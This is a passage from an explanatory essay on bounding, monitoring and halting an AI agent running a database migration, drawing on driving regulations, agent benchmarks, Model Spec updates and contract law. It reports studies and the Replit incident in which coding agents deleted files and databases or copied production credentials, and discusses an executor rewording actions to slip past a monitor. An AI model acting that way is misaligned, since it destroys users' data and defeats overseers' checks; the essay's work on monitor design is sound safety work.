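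The new UN rules also rely less on fixed tests. Session reports on the page for GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describe a greater emphasis on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the system is safe, and monitoring of vehicles in use.

### What happens at the boundary

When a vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD on a motorway, the EU rules require a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle slows to a standstill in the safest place it can find, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², and warns its operator if it has one. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm the cause has gone. Under UN Regulation 157, which assumes a driver in the seat, the car first prompts the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond properly, the car must be able to stop by itself, according to the text on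 MarkLines.

The author of an AI plan should likewise write down what a halt consists of. For the migration, the safe stopping state depends on how far the job has got:

- **Before the switch**, the executor stops copying and lifts the freeze, and the application stays on the old database. The company loses a night's work.
- **After the switch**, the application stays on the new database, the executor skips the clean-up, and the backup stays where it is.

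Stopping takes time, so it has to begin before the vehicle reaches the limit. The EU rules therefore require vehicles to anticipate exits from the ODD. Braking at 4 m/s², a car doing 30 km/h needs about 9 metres to stop, and a car doing 130 km/h needs about 163. Aircraft and boilers have similar margins. A stall warning sounds while the aircraft is flying slightly above its stalling speed, and a boiler's pressure alarm goes off before the relief valve opens. The warning gives someone a chance to act before the outer limit, which is there in case nobody does.

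The size of the margin depends on how fast the quantity is moving and how long a response takes:

warning level = limit − rate of use × (time for the approver to answer + time to stop safely)

Sensors also give false readings sometimes. The European Commission's valet parking rules let a car continue if it only appeared to leave its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, and is then found to be inside it. Similarly, a monitor can recheck a reading such as free disk space before halting the run. Rechecking doesn't help with an email to the wrong person, because the email has already been sent.

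### A warning level and a limit for run 4

To turn "about six hours and $200" into limits, the author has to ask the approver at what point they would rather abandon the migration than continue. Suppose the job starts at 10 p.m., staff need to edit customer records from 6 a.m., and the approver may spend up to $400 without asking a manager. The limits are then eight hours and $400.

If the approver can answer a message within an hour, and returning to the safe state takes up to half an hour, the warnings must come at least 90 minutes before the limits. The time warning should therefore come at six and a half hours. The spending warning depends on the executor's rate of spending, which the author can't know in advance, so the author should assume a bad case. The plan implies about $33 an hour. At double that rate, 90 minutes would cost $100, so the warning should come at $300.

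| | Plan's estimate | Warning | Limit | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 hours | 6.5 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours |
| Cost | $200 | $300 | $400 | $520 |

Run 4 crossed both limits, so it deviated in its time and cost, though not in its steps.

If the executor spent steadily, it reached $300 after about five hours and ten minutes. A monitor would have messaged the approver at that point, and the approver would have learned that the copy tool had failed and could have raised the limits. If they had raised them to ten hours and $600, the same run would have conformed. If they had slept through the message, the monitor would have started the safe stop an hour later and finished it at about six hours and 40 minutes, with around $387 spent.

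Treating the estimate as the limit, though simpler, would halt many ordinary migrations, because an honest estimate is too low about half the time. If the company has data from past runs, it would be a better basis for the numbers than the approver's guess.

The monitor also needs an up-to-date measure of spending. Cloud bills can lag behind use by hours, so in practice the monitor has to estimate the cost from running machines and their hourly prices. It should include spending the executor has already committed to, such as the price of a server it has rented until morning.

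### An envelope for a software agent

A software agent's environment includes everything its credentials let it reach, and most of its dangerous actions involve reading, changing, deleting or sending something. Here is an envelope for the migration.

| Question | Limit | How the monitor can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| What may the executor read? | Both databases and the migration's own configuration | Access logs |
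| What may it change? | The new database, the freeze on the old one, and the setting that tells the application which database to use | Database logs and a copy of the settings |
| What may it delete? | Temporary files that it created during this run, and never the backup | File logs |
| What may it send, and to whom? | Customer records to the new database and the backup server, and messages to the approver | Network logs |
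| How much may it use? | $400 | A running estimate |
| For how long? | Eight hours, after which its credentials expire | A clock |
| Under what conditions? | No other program is writing to the old database after the freeze | The list of open connections |

Run 3 breaks the limit on deletion, regardless of the clean-up's label in the log. Runs 1 and 2 stay inside the envelope. Run 2 skipped the backup test, but the envelope contains no required steps.

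The executor will also need to read things that nobody thought to list, such as a manual page. *Overeager Coding Agents* offers a way to handle this. In the paper, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define an out-of-scope action, which they call "overeager", roughly as follows:

op is overeager if op ∉ A, and either op changes something or op reads something in R

Here op is a single action, A is the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and R is a list of sensitive data, such as passwords and command history. Any unauthorised change counts, but an unauthorised read counts only if it accesses something in R. Thinking about a forbidden action or offering to do it doesn't count.

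The word "implicitly" is difficult to apply. Two people could accept the formula and still disagree about whether a request to tidy up a folder authorises deleting an old settings file. Qu and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by listing particular forbidden actions for each scenario. They acknowledge that the method works only where someone can list the boundaries before the run.

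### Limits on totals

Limits on single actions aren't enough, because permitted actions add up. Suppose the executor may send at most 500 customer records to an outside address-checking service in one request. After 80 requests, the service has all 40,000 records, and every request was within the limit. An hourly limit has a similar weakness, since 100 deletions an hour comes to 800 over an eight-hour night.

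The monitor therefore needs running totals. Before each action, it should check that:

total so far + the most this action could add ≤ limit

The monitor has to count the most an action could add to the running total, because it often learns the true amount only afterwards. A query might return ten rows or all of them. If the executor starts several helper agents, they must share one limit, or each must get a fixed part of it. Otherwise ten helpers with a $400 limit each could spend $4,000. The running total must also survive a restart.

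What a limit should count depends on the harm. If the network fails and the executor copies all 40,000 records again, it has moved 80,000 records. That matters for cost but not for privacy, because the same records went to the same authorised place. So a privacy limit should count distinct records per recipient. For the backup file that was public for ten minutes, the useful measure is how long outsiders could reach it.

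Some effects are harmful only in combination. A customer's date of birth, postcode and sex may each be harmless to release, but together they often identify one person. A separate counter for each field would miss this, so the plan's author has to forbid releasing all three together.

### How often agents exceed the request

Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios with harmless requests that an agent could complete without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old settings file that holds the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agent products destroyed the settings file. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder, and the run still passed the automatic success check because the rubbish was gone.

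The study included about 7,500 trials with four products and six models. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, it also compared two versions of each prompt that were identical except for a statement of what the user had authorised. When Claude Code ran the model GLM-4.6, it overstepped in 0.0% of scenarios with the statement and 17.1% (13 of 76) without it. Without the statement, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

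The effect of stating the scope was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied details such as the phrasing and the files. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of the scenarios that stated no boundary and only 2.6 percentage points less often when the boundary was explicit, a difference that could easily be chance. Qu and colleagues chose the smaller set of 76 scenarios by hand and regard the result from it as an upper bound. That result was also unstable. With a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 6.6%. Stating the scope takes a sentence or two and probably helps, but an approver shouldn't expect it to prevent all overstepping.

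The choice of product made a larger difference. The table shows how often each product overstepped in the full set when running the same three models.

| Agent product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to its asking before it continues. Asking doesn't seem to have reduced task completion much, since OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and the others completed 70–74%, though OpenHands' figures leave out runs that timed out. The researchers tested the products with their permission gates disabled, so the results for Claude Code don't apply to its auto mode. The program also flagged some runs wrongly, as people who rechecked 50 runs agreed with 19 of the 25 it had flagged.

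In the follow-up study, *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 trials with the same four products and five models and found overstepping in 19.51% of them. The ranking was reversed, and OpenHands was now the worst, with an average rate of 36.16%. Its rate with Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.1% in the first study to 42.8%.

The second study steered its trials towards the kinds of scenario that had already provoked overstepping and added small nudges to the prompts, so its figures are higher than ordinary use would produce. It also used a broader definition of overstepping than the first. As well as the listed forbidden actions, it counted any run that left the folder with a file added or removed, unless the request called for the change. Qu and colleagues concede that this flags some changes a user would have accepted. They suggest that the broader definition and the steering both raised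 the rates, but they don't separate the two effects. An approver who chose a product based on either study's ranking would be relying heavily on how that study counted overstepping.

### Measuring side effects against a baseline

The broader rule in *SNARE* checks for side effects by comparing the files before and after the run. The state before the run is only one of several possible baselines, and each can give a wrong answer.

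**The state at the start.** The monitor saves a snapshot before the run and treats every unplanned difference as a side effect. In run 5, it therefore wrongly attributes to the executor a table that another team added. It also misses harm that consists of something not happening. Suppose a nightly program writes birthday discounts into the old database, and the freeze blocks it. The discounts still match the evening's snapshot, so the monitor detects no side effect.

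The monitor can compare the result with what would have happened if the executor had not run that night. By this measure, the missing discounts count and the other team's table doesn't. But nobody can observe that outcome, so the monitor has to estimate it, perhaps from the previous evening's logs. It also has to subtract the migration's intended effects, which show up as differences too.

A rehearsal can set limits on a plan's effects. The executor carries out the approved plan on a copy of the system, and the monitor records everything that changes. During the real run, any change not recorded in the rehearsal is suspect. The rehearsal covers the intended effects, but a copy rarely includes the other teams and programs that share the real database.

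For many purposes, the plan's author can avoid choosing a baseline by giving the executor its own database account. The database's log then lists every direct change the executor makes under the executor's name, and the other team's table under that team's name. Indirect effects still need a baseline. If the executor updates a record and the database sends a notification in response, the notification may be logged under another account, or only in the email system's log.

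Any baseline also needs a list of differences to ignore. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 7,400 programming tasks from 115 real software projects, with 11 measures of misbehaviour. The benchmark detects unrequested file changes by comparing the project with its original snapshot, but ignores cache files and temporary files that the agent removes before it finishes. On tasks that asked an agent to run or test a function, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 left unrequested files behind in 79% of runs, but failed the task itself in only 0.5%. Many of these files were probably test scripts. The tasks allowed an isolated test script where the agent needed one, so a user might consider a leftover script merely untidy.

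Other results are harder to excuse. On the same tasks, OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the surrounding system, such as installing packages, in 53% of runs. On file management tasks, smolagents with GPT-5 deleted files without being asked in 24% of runs. Current models are stronger, so these rates may have fallen.

The benchmark also has a measure for wasted resources. Because it sets no numerical limit, such as $400, a language model has to read the log and decide whether the agent used too much, for example by looping endlessly or repeating a command that kept failing. The model that Do and colleagues chose as judge agreed with people 93.5% of the time on this measure, while DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed only 48% of the time.

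### Enforcing the limits

A limit can be a written instruction to the executor or a mechanism that prevents the action. Do and colleagues compared the two using Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent frameworks. The figures are average rates across their measures of misbehaviour.

| Setting | smolagents | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.77% | 18.19% |
| Written rules | 13.02% | 17.04% |
| Special-purpose tools | 10.54% | 15.79% |
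| Rules and tools selected for each task | 6.11% | 12.31% |

Written rules alone changed little. Narrower tools, such as one that can edit only the body of a single function, helped more. Giving the agent only the rules and tools its task needed worked best. OpenHands still bypassed the new tools in some runs because its ordinary file editor and command line remained available.

This seems to conflict with the result that Claude Code overstepped far less when the prompt stated the scope. One difference is that those prompts stated what the user had authorised for that particular task, while the written rules here were general advice, such as inspecting the relevant files first. An instruction like "don't delete the backup" is more likely to work than "be careful with files", but the executor is still able to delete the backup in both cases.

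In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The deletion removed the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to the AI Incident Database entry that Qu and colleagues cite in *SNARE*. The agent's credentials allowed the deletion regardless of what it had read about the freeze.

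For the migration, the author should therefore give the executor an account that can't delete backups and can't write to the old database once the freeze is on. The credentials should expire at the time limit, except those needed for the safe stop. Attempts to cross these limits will fail harmlessly, but the monitor should still record them. One refused deletion may be a mistake, but repeated attempts to get around the refusal are a good reason to halt.

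### Permitted actions that serve the wrong purpose

An executor can stay within every limit and still do the wrong thing. It is allowed to write to the new database, so it could fill the postcode column with nonsense. It could spend $150 of its $400 budget on a job for someone else. Because it is also allowed to read the customer records, it could add a table to the new database that ranks customers by how easily a salesperson could talk them into an upgrade.

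One request in the *SNARE* trials was to move an old database to a new structure, reusing the existing configuration. All four agents shown in the paper's example opened a settings file and copied live production credentials into the migration script, when a reference to the setting would have been enough. A list of permitted files wouldn't have caught this if it let the agent read the configuration and write the script, as many authors' lists would. The harm came from moving a secret from one permitted place to another. The author could add a rule that no password may appear in any file the executor writes, but only after thinking of the problem.

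Adding rules for every misuse would eventually make the envelope a very long list, and an executor that did nothing all night would still be within the limits. The migration therefore still needs its bound steps and its goal. Comparing checksums would detect the nonsense postcodes, and checking that the new database contains only the planned tables would detect the sales ranking. Neither check would detect the $150, which is within the budget and leaves nothing behind in the database, so someone has to look at what the money bought.

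## How ambiguous wording defeats a deviation-triggered halt

In run 3, the executor deleted the only backup while carrying out the step "clean up leftover files". The backup was arguably a leftover file, since the migration had produced it and the application didn't use it. Whether the monitor should have stopped the deletion depends on what the approver took the step to include, and the approver may never have thought about the backup.

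"Leftover files" could mean only the temporary files that the executor made during the night, or every file the migration produced that the application doesn't need. If the approver vaguely had the narrower meaning in mind, the outcome depends on which meaning the executor and the monitor each adopt.

| Executor's reading | Monitor's reading | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | The backup survives and the run passes |
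| Narrow | Broad | The backup survives, but the monitor flags the clean-up as unfinished |
| Broad | Narrow | The monitor stops the deletion, provided it checks commands before they run |
| Broad | Broad | The executor deletes the backup and the run passes |

If the executor and monitor both adopt the broad reading, the log matches the monitor's interpretation of the plan, and the company loses its backup without anything malfunctioning. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either interpreted the plan as the approver intended, and weaker still if the same model fills both roles.

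The monitor may also detect both readings but have no way to find out which one the approver accepted. It then has to guess, so it may halt an action one day and allow the same action the next. After it halts good work a few times, staff will probably start pressing "continue" without reading the message, even when the executor is about to delete something important.

The executor can adapt as well. If the monitor blocks "delete the backup" but accepts "remove temporary migration artefacts", an executor that is only trying to finish may settle on the second description. It may reuse that description on later nights if it keeps notes, or if its developers train it on runs that finished without a halt.

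### Where the ambiguity comes from

Each row below shows a different source of ambiguity. The conflicting clauses are an addition to the migration plan, but a company with a privacy policy could easily have both.

| Source | Wording | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vague term | "Clean up leftover files" | Temporary files only | Everything the application doesn't use |
| An unstated purpose | "Back up the records" | To undo a failed migration, so keep it for a week | To meet a legal duty, so keep it for years |
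| Silence about a case | Nothing about the copy tool failing | The executor may write its own script | The executor must stop |
| Conflicting clauses | "Leave no customer data outside the new database" and "keep a backup" | Delete the backup | Keep the backup |
| An estimate that may be a limit | "About six hours and $200" | A forecast | A ceiling |

Silence is the hardest of these to find by rereading the plan, because no word looks doubtful. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school rule that students cannot use AI for their homework. The rule clearly doesn't prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself on the course material, but a careful reader might hesitate to say the rule permits it.

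They measure ambiguity by asking a group of raters how a rule applies to particular cases. Each rater answers whether the rule permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. The two answers are combined into a number from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), and x is the average over all raters:

disagreement on a case = 4x(1 − x)

The result is 0 if all the raters give the same clear answer. It is 1 if they split evenly or are all undecided.

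Suppose ten colleagues judge which files the executor may delete under the instruction "clean up leftover files". All ten include the copy tool's temporary files, eight include the night's logs, and four include the backup. The disagreement score is 0 for the temporary files, 0.64 for the logs and 0.96 for the backup. Dong and colleagues compare rules by their average score across cases, which here is 0.53. For a plan, the separate scores are more useful, because one disputed deletion can matter more than twenty undisputed ones.

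### How much readers disagree

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five language models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the constitution Anthropic had published for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85%.

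One dissenter in five is a low threshold, and these rules are vaguer than most steps in a migration plan. Current models may also agree more than these older ones did. But Dong and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2026 study by Clifford and colleagues, in which different executors of the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time.

Part of the disagreement comes from how broadly a model reads a rule. Under "minimize harm", a model might count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm too. All five models in He and colleagues' study leaned towards broad readings on average. Reading a prohibition broadly is cautious, but reading a permission broadly is not, because a model allowed to delete "leftover files" will delete more if it reads that phrase broadly.

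Language models are only a moderately good guide to where people will disagree. Dong and colleagues had 30 Americans judge each of 20 university speech policies against 20 real controversies, and compared the results with those from raters simulated by a language model. The two rankings of the policies by ambiguity had a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much less well. On a separate set designed to include decisive-sounding policies that would divide people, the direct ratings nearly reversed the intended order. Asking a model "is this plan clear?" is therefore unlikely to reveal much, and working through specific files and failures is more likely to expose a problem.

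Several copies of one model are a poor substitute for several readers. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that a model's answers vary less than those of a comparable group of people, so five copies of the monitor could agree on a phrase that would divide the company's staff. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related danger in legal interpretation. A model asked about a contested word such as "landscaping" may present one meaning as a fact about ordinary usage, so the judge doesn't see the rival meanings in dispute.

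### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether a rule's words can settle a case without considering its purpose. In a 1958 article, H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars is debatable. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, which a judge has to decide on some other basis, such as the rule's aims.

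Lon Fuller replied the same year with the example of a working military truck that some local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule was meant to keep it out. Fuller argued that cars seem to be an easy case only because any purpose the rule might have, whether quiet or pedestrian safety, would exclude them.

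He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, has nodded off upright on a bench. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but isn't asleep yet. Only the first man has broken the law as written, though it was surely aimed at the second.

In practice, people consider both a rule's text and its purpose when judging whether someone broke it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* describes experiments in which participants read about a ban on shoes in an apartment, introduced to keep the floor clean. Someone in brand-new shoes breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose, while someone else might follow the text and still dirty the floor. Both text and purpose affected whether participants saw a violation. Under the strict eight-step list, run 1 breaks the text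 but not the purpose, as the brand-new shoes do, and run 3 follows the text but defeats the purpose.

### Working to rule

Workers sometimes protest by following their rules exactly. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott describes Paris taxi drivers who stop traffic by all obeying the traffic code at once, and workers at the equipment manufacturer Caterpillar who went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing these were slower than their own methods. A monitor comparing either group with the written rules would have found fewer deviations than usual.

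The English Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in 1972, when it decided that railway workers who were working to rule were in breach of their contracts. Lord Denning compared them to a driver hired to take someone to the station who deliberately goes slowly so that the passenger misses the train. The driver has broken the contract despite doing what its words required.

Denning's reasoning relies on the driver's bad intention, which a monitor can't easily infer from a log. The executor in run 3 may have had no bad intention and just thought the approver wanted a tidy disk. The definition should therefore depend on how the action affects the plan's purpose, without requiring the monitor to prove a motive.

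Even a careful author probably can't avoid these problems by writing everything down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), explain why this doesn't work for contracts. The parties can't foresee every circumstance, and describing even the foreseeable ones can cost more than it is worth. Some things can't go in the contract because no court could verify them. They argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons.

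Their example is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because nobody mentioned vases. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it, because courts and ordinary social norms add many implied terms to employment. "Don't destroy the only backup" is an implied term of this kind, and most database administrators wouldn't expect to see it in writing. A capable executor may well know it too. But an approver who relies on implied terms needs the executor and the monitor to infer the same ones, and the studies of disagreement suggest that they often won't.

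### Letter or spirit as the default

There are good reasons to make the plan's literal wording the default. The wording is the only thing the approver can be shown to have accepted. A monitor can apply it quickly, two monitors are more likely to reach the same verdict, and the executor can't get around a limit by arguing that the approver would surely have agreed to cross it. The drawbacks are that run 3 may pass and that the monitor halts harmless variations the author forgot to allow.

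Defaulting to the plan's spirit would probably catch run 3 and ignore a change of order that affects nothing, but it would let the executor justify almost anything. An executor running late could skip the backup test on the grounds that the approver really wants a working application by morning. The monitor would also have to judge purposes that nobody wrote down, so its verdicts would be less predictable.

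OpenAI addressed the same choice on 29 October 2026 in a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions so that they can use judgment in cases their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on this tension. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. Under the Spec, the model should raise the consideration and help the person think about it, without treating a prediction of their eventual decision as a decision already made.

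Under the Spec, as Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions and seek clarification where needed. It should also not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or doing it indirectly. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports new guidance on how earlier conversations and other context should inform the model's view of what people intend. This could help an executor, but it makes monitoring harder. If the executor has read months of messages from the approver and the monitor has only the plan, the two may reasonably interpret it differently. These provisions are also aims, and Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

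The safest default is to require every action to fit both the approved plan's wording and its stated purpose. The executor must ask before taking an action that the wording allows but that would defeat the purpose. It must also ask before taking an action outside the wording, even if the action seems to serve the purpose. Run 3 fails under this default, as does the executor that skips the test to save time.

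This leads to more questions and halts, which is tolerable only if the author has already loosened the steps enough to cover something like run 1. The author could also limit the purpose check to actions that delete, send or overwrite something, since a wrong guess about a file read seldom matters. Contract law excuses small departures from a contract's wording under the doctrine of substantial performance, but a court applies it after the work is done.

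### What more exact wording achieved

Schabert and Peters tested how much a procedure's wording matters before comparing ways to deliver it. They rewrote informal operating procedures using MUST, SHOULD and MAY, which a 1997 convention for internet standards defines as different levels of requirement. For example, "Calculate the safety data sheet score" became an instruction that the model MUST call one particular tool. Across 12 business domains, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83%.

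In early experiments, inserting the keywords without other changes produced a negligible improvement. Attaching a description of the tools to the informal procedure added less than one percentage point. In addition to using the keywords, the effective version matched each step to an exact tool and its parameters, stated the thresholds for each decision and covered the edge cases. Changing "should" to "MUST" throughout a plan probably does not make it much clearer on its own.

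The better wording also raised the share of correct answers that the model reached without calling at least half of the expected tools, from 0.3% to 5.1%. Schabert and Peters attribute this to the formal procedure letting the model infer answers without doing the work. For instance, if a procedure states exactly which customers count as high-risk, a model may be able to guess the category from the application form. Most of the improvement remains when these answers are excluded, because the share of all runs that both called at least half of the expected tools and got the right answer still rose from 61% to 78%. Some of the improvement may come from corrections the researchers made to the formal procedures after pilot runs on the same tasks.

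Exact wording therefore helps the monitor, which can check whether a named tool call is in the log. The executor can also learn from that wording what a passing result looks like, which is another reason to bind the steps that produce evidence.

### Comparing the remedies

Stating a plan's purpose takes little effort. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, the Spec's preamble should help resolve ambiguity in how to apply the Spec, but OpenAI doesn't want its models to autonomously pursue the goal of benefiting humanity. A plan's purpose should likewise help choose between readings of a step but never grant extra permission.

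But a step's stated purpose can seem to justify the wrong action. If the clean-up is meant to free disk space, the backup is probably the largest file and the first that should be deleted. If it is meant to remove stray copies of customer data, the backup is the largest stray copy. The reason to keep the backup is the purpose of a different step, which is to let the company undo the migration if a fault appears during the following week. The author has to state the purposes of both steps, and will then probably notice the conflict.

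Examples of what does and doesn't count as deviation are more precise than a general definition. OpenAI's researchers attach a short note to each of the 596 prompts they use to test whether models follow the company's Model Spec, explaining what compliance means in that case. In one, a developer has limited the model to a single haiku per response and the user asks for three. Under the note, only one haiku complies. Guo and Wolfe (2026) write in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that the Spec should be sufficient in theory, but that in practice the notes made the automated grading more accurate and took little human effort.

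The examples have to be difficult. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have overdetermined answers, which don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. For the clean-up step, an empty temporary folder is too easy to be a useful example, so the author should use the backup, and perhaps the logs. A list of protected files can also mislead, because a reader may infer that anything missing from it can be deleted.

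No list of examples covers everything, so the plan also needs a default for actions it doesn't mention. Forbidding whatever the plan doesn't permit is safer but stops more ordinary work. In the April 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) addressed a related problem by asking the model to default to inaction when two of the highest-level principles conflicted.

Doing nothing works very well as the default for the clean-up step. If the executor isn't sure about a file, it can leave the file alone and list it for the morning, which uses only some extra disk space. Doing nothing works much less well in the middle of the migration because the freeze would stay on, so the default there should be the safe stop the author has already described.

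Someone also has to decide what a phrase means when the plan doesn't make it clear. Naming that person in the plan prevents the executor from ruling on its own permissions, and recording each ruling helps keep the meaning of "leftover files" the same next month. Courts follow precedent partly for this reason. They also tend to read an unclear contract clause against whoever drafted it. That convention is useful here because coding agents now often write the plans that users approve, and an executor shouldn't benefit from a loose clause it drafted.

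If a model interprets the rules, telling it how to read them can help. When He and colleagues told their five models which interpretive approach to use, such as reading a rule narrowly, the models generally disagreed less on the five most disputed rules, although the effect varied by rule and approach. Rewriting rules worked better in a separate test, in which one model judged cases under 12 different approaches. Rewriting a rule about minimising "overall threats to humanity" reduced disagreement from 0.413 to 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

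Rewording a rule so that readers interpret it consistently can, however, change what it requires. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, and the revised rule only forbids promoting or condoning it. Most of the seven people who checked the revision didn't consider the shift in meaning substantial. But a response that gives a soup recipe clearly satisfies the revised rule, and it's doubtful that it satisfies the original. Similarly, replacing "clean up leftover files" with "don't delete the backup" would end the disagreement but remove the duty to clean up. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee agreement with what the rule's author meant.

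Asking the approver is the only remedy that reveals what they want, but it is slow, and the approver may not answer at three in the morning. Huang and colleagues' tests also showed that agents do not ask often enough for an author to depend on it. Most of the questions should come before approval, when they take a minute each. The author can try a dozen awkward cases on two colleagues and a couple of different models, then ask the approver only about the cases where their answers differ.

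For the clean-up step, this might produce the following wording:

> Delete the temporary files that the executor created during this run, including the copy tool's export file, so no stray copies of customer data remain. Keep the backup for at least seven days so the company can undo the migration. Leave any other file in place and list it in the morning report. The approver decides any question about what this step covers.

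This wording is about sixteen times as long as the original, which is too long for every step of a plan that someone has to read, but justified for a deletion. With it, a monitor that checks commands before they run blocks the deletion in run 3, however the executor interprets "leftover".

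## Contract law tests for whether a departure matters

Even when a plan's wording is clear, the executor may do something slightly different, and someone has to decide whether the difference matters. Judges have long faced this question with builders, who seldom follow a specification in every detail. If every line of a building contract were a condition of payment, an owner could live in a finished house and refuse to pay for it because one doorknob was wrong.

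American courts avoid this with the doctrine of substantial performance. A builder who has done substantially what the contract required can claim the price, and the owner can claim compensation for whatever is missing or wrong. A failure too serious to count as substantial performance is a material breach. The owner can then withhold the rest of the price, though the builder may still recover something for the value of the work.

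### The wrong brand of pipe

The best-known case is Jacob & Youngs v. Kent, which New York's highest court decided 4–3 in 1921. Open Casebook's *Breach and Damages* reprints both opinions.

Jacob & Youngs built a country house for George Kent at a cost of more than $77,000. The specification required plumbing pipe of Reading manufacture. Work ended in June 1914 and Kent moved in. The following March he learned that some of the pipe came from other factories, and the architect told the builders to redo the plumbing. Most of the pipe was inside the walls by then, so they would have had to demolish substantial parts of the house. They refused, and sued for the last $3,483.46 of the price. At trial they offered evidence that the other pipe was the same in quality, appearance, cost and market value, but the judge excluded it and directed a verdict for Kent.

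Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, distinguished promises from conditions. If a promise is also a condition, breaking it releases the other side from its duty to pay. Otherwise, the party who broke it owes only compensation. Kent's contract didn't make clear which applied to the pipe, so Cardozo asked what the parties had probably intended. He thought people building a house were unlikely to want ruinous penalties for trivial mistakes, and he wouldn't assume they did unless they had said so.

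Cardozo had courts separate important departures from trivial ones by weighing the purpose of the requirement, the owner's wishes, the builder's excuse and the cruelty of insisting on the exact terms, with no set formula. The excuse here was a subcontractor's inattention. Reading pipe differed from other makes only in the manufacturer's name, stamped on it every six or seven feet, and even the architect missed the difference when inspecting it. But Cardozo did not give builders a general right to install whatever they consider "just as good", and he would not allow any change that substantially frustrated the contract's purpose.

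Owners can usually claim the cost of fixing a defect. Cardozo made an exception where that cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit, and there the owner gets only the loss in value. His example was a foundation built partly of New Hampshire granite when the contract specified Vermont granite of the same quality. The loss in value from Kent's pipe was nominal or nothing, so Kent had to pay the balance.

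Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, didn't accept that the mistake was innocent. The builders' superintendent had pointed out the requirement to the plumbing foreman, and together they had checked the first delivery of about 1,000 feet. Nobody checked the later deliveries, and McLaughlin estimated that only about two-fifths of the pipe was of the right make. He also thought it didn't matter why Kent wanted Reading pipe. Even if it was a whim, Kent had contracted for it and owed nothing more until he got it.

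Kent asked the New York Court of Appeals to rehear the case. The contract also required the builders to replace defective work, but in a ruling of a few lines, *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), the court treated that promise like the promise about the pipe. If the defect was trivial and innocent, a builder who broke the promise owed only damages.

Run 4 would be similar if the migration plan had named a copy tool. Cardozo would have asked why the plan named that tool, while McLaughlin would have required the executor to use it whatever the reason.

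### A streaked roof and a misplaced wall

The defect in *O. W. Grun Roofing & Construction Co. v. Cope* (Cadena, 1975) looks just as minor. A contractor agreed to put a new roof on Mrs. Cope's house for $648, in brown shingles called "russet glow". The roof would keep the rain out, but it had yellow streaks. The contractor replaced some shingles, but the new ones didn't match, and only the western side was a uniform colour.

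The jury found that this wasn't substantial performance, and the Texas appeal court upheld the verdict. Mrs. Cope owed nothing for the roof and received $122.60, the difference between the agreed price and the higher current cost of a proper roof. Cadena asked whether the parties had planned only a sound roof or one that was also a single colour. He thought taste could be decisive when the work was on someone's own home, and there was evidence that only a completely new roof would give Mrs. Cope what she had chosen.

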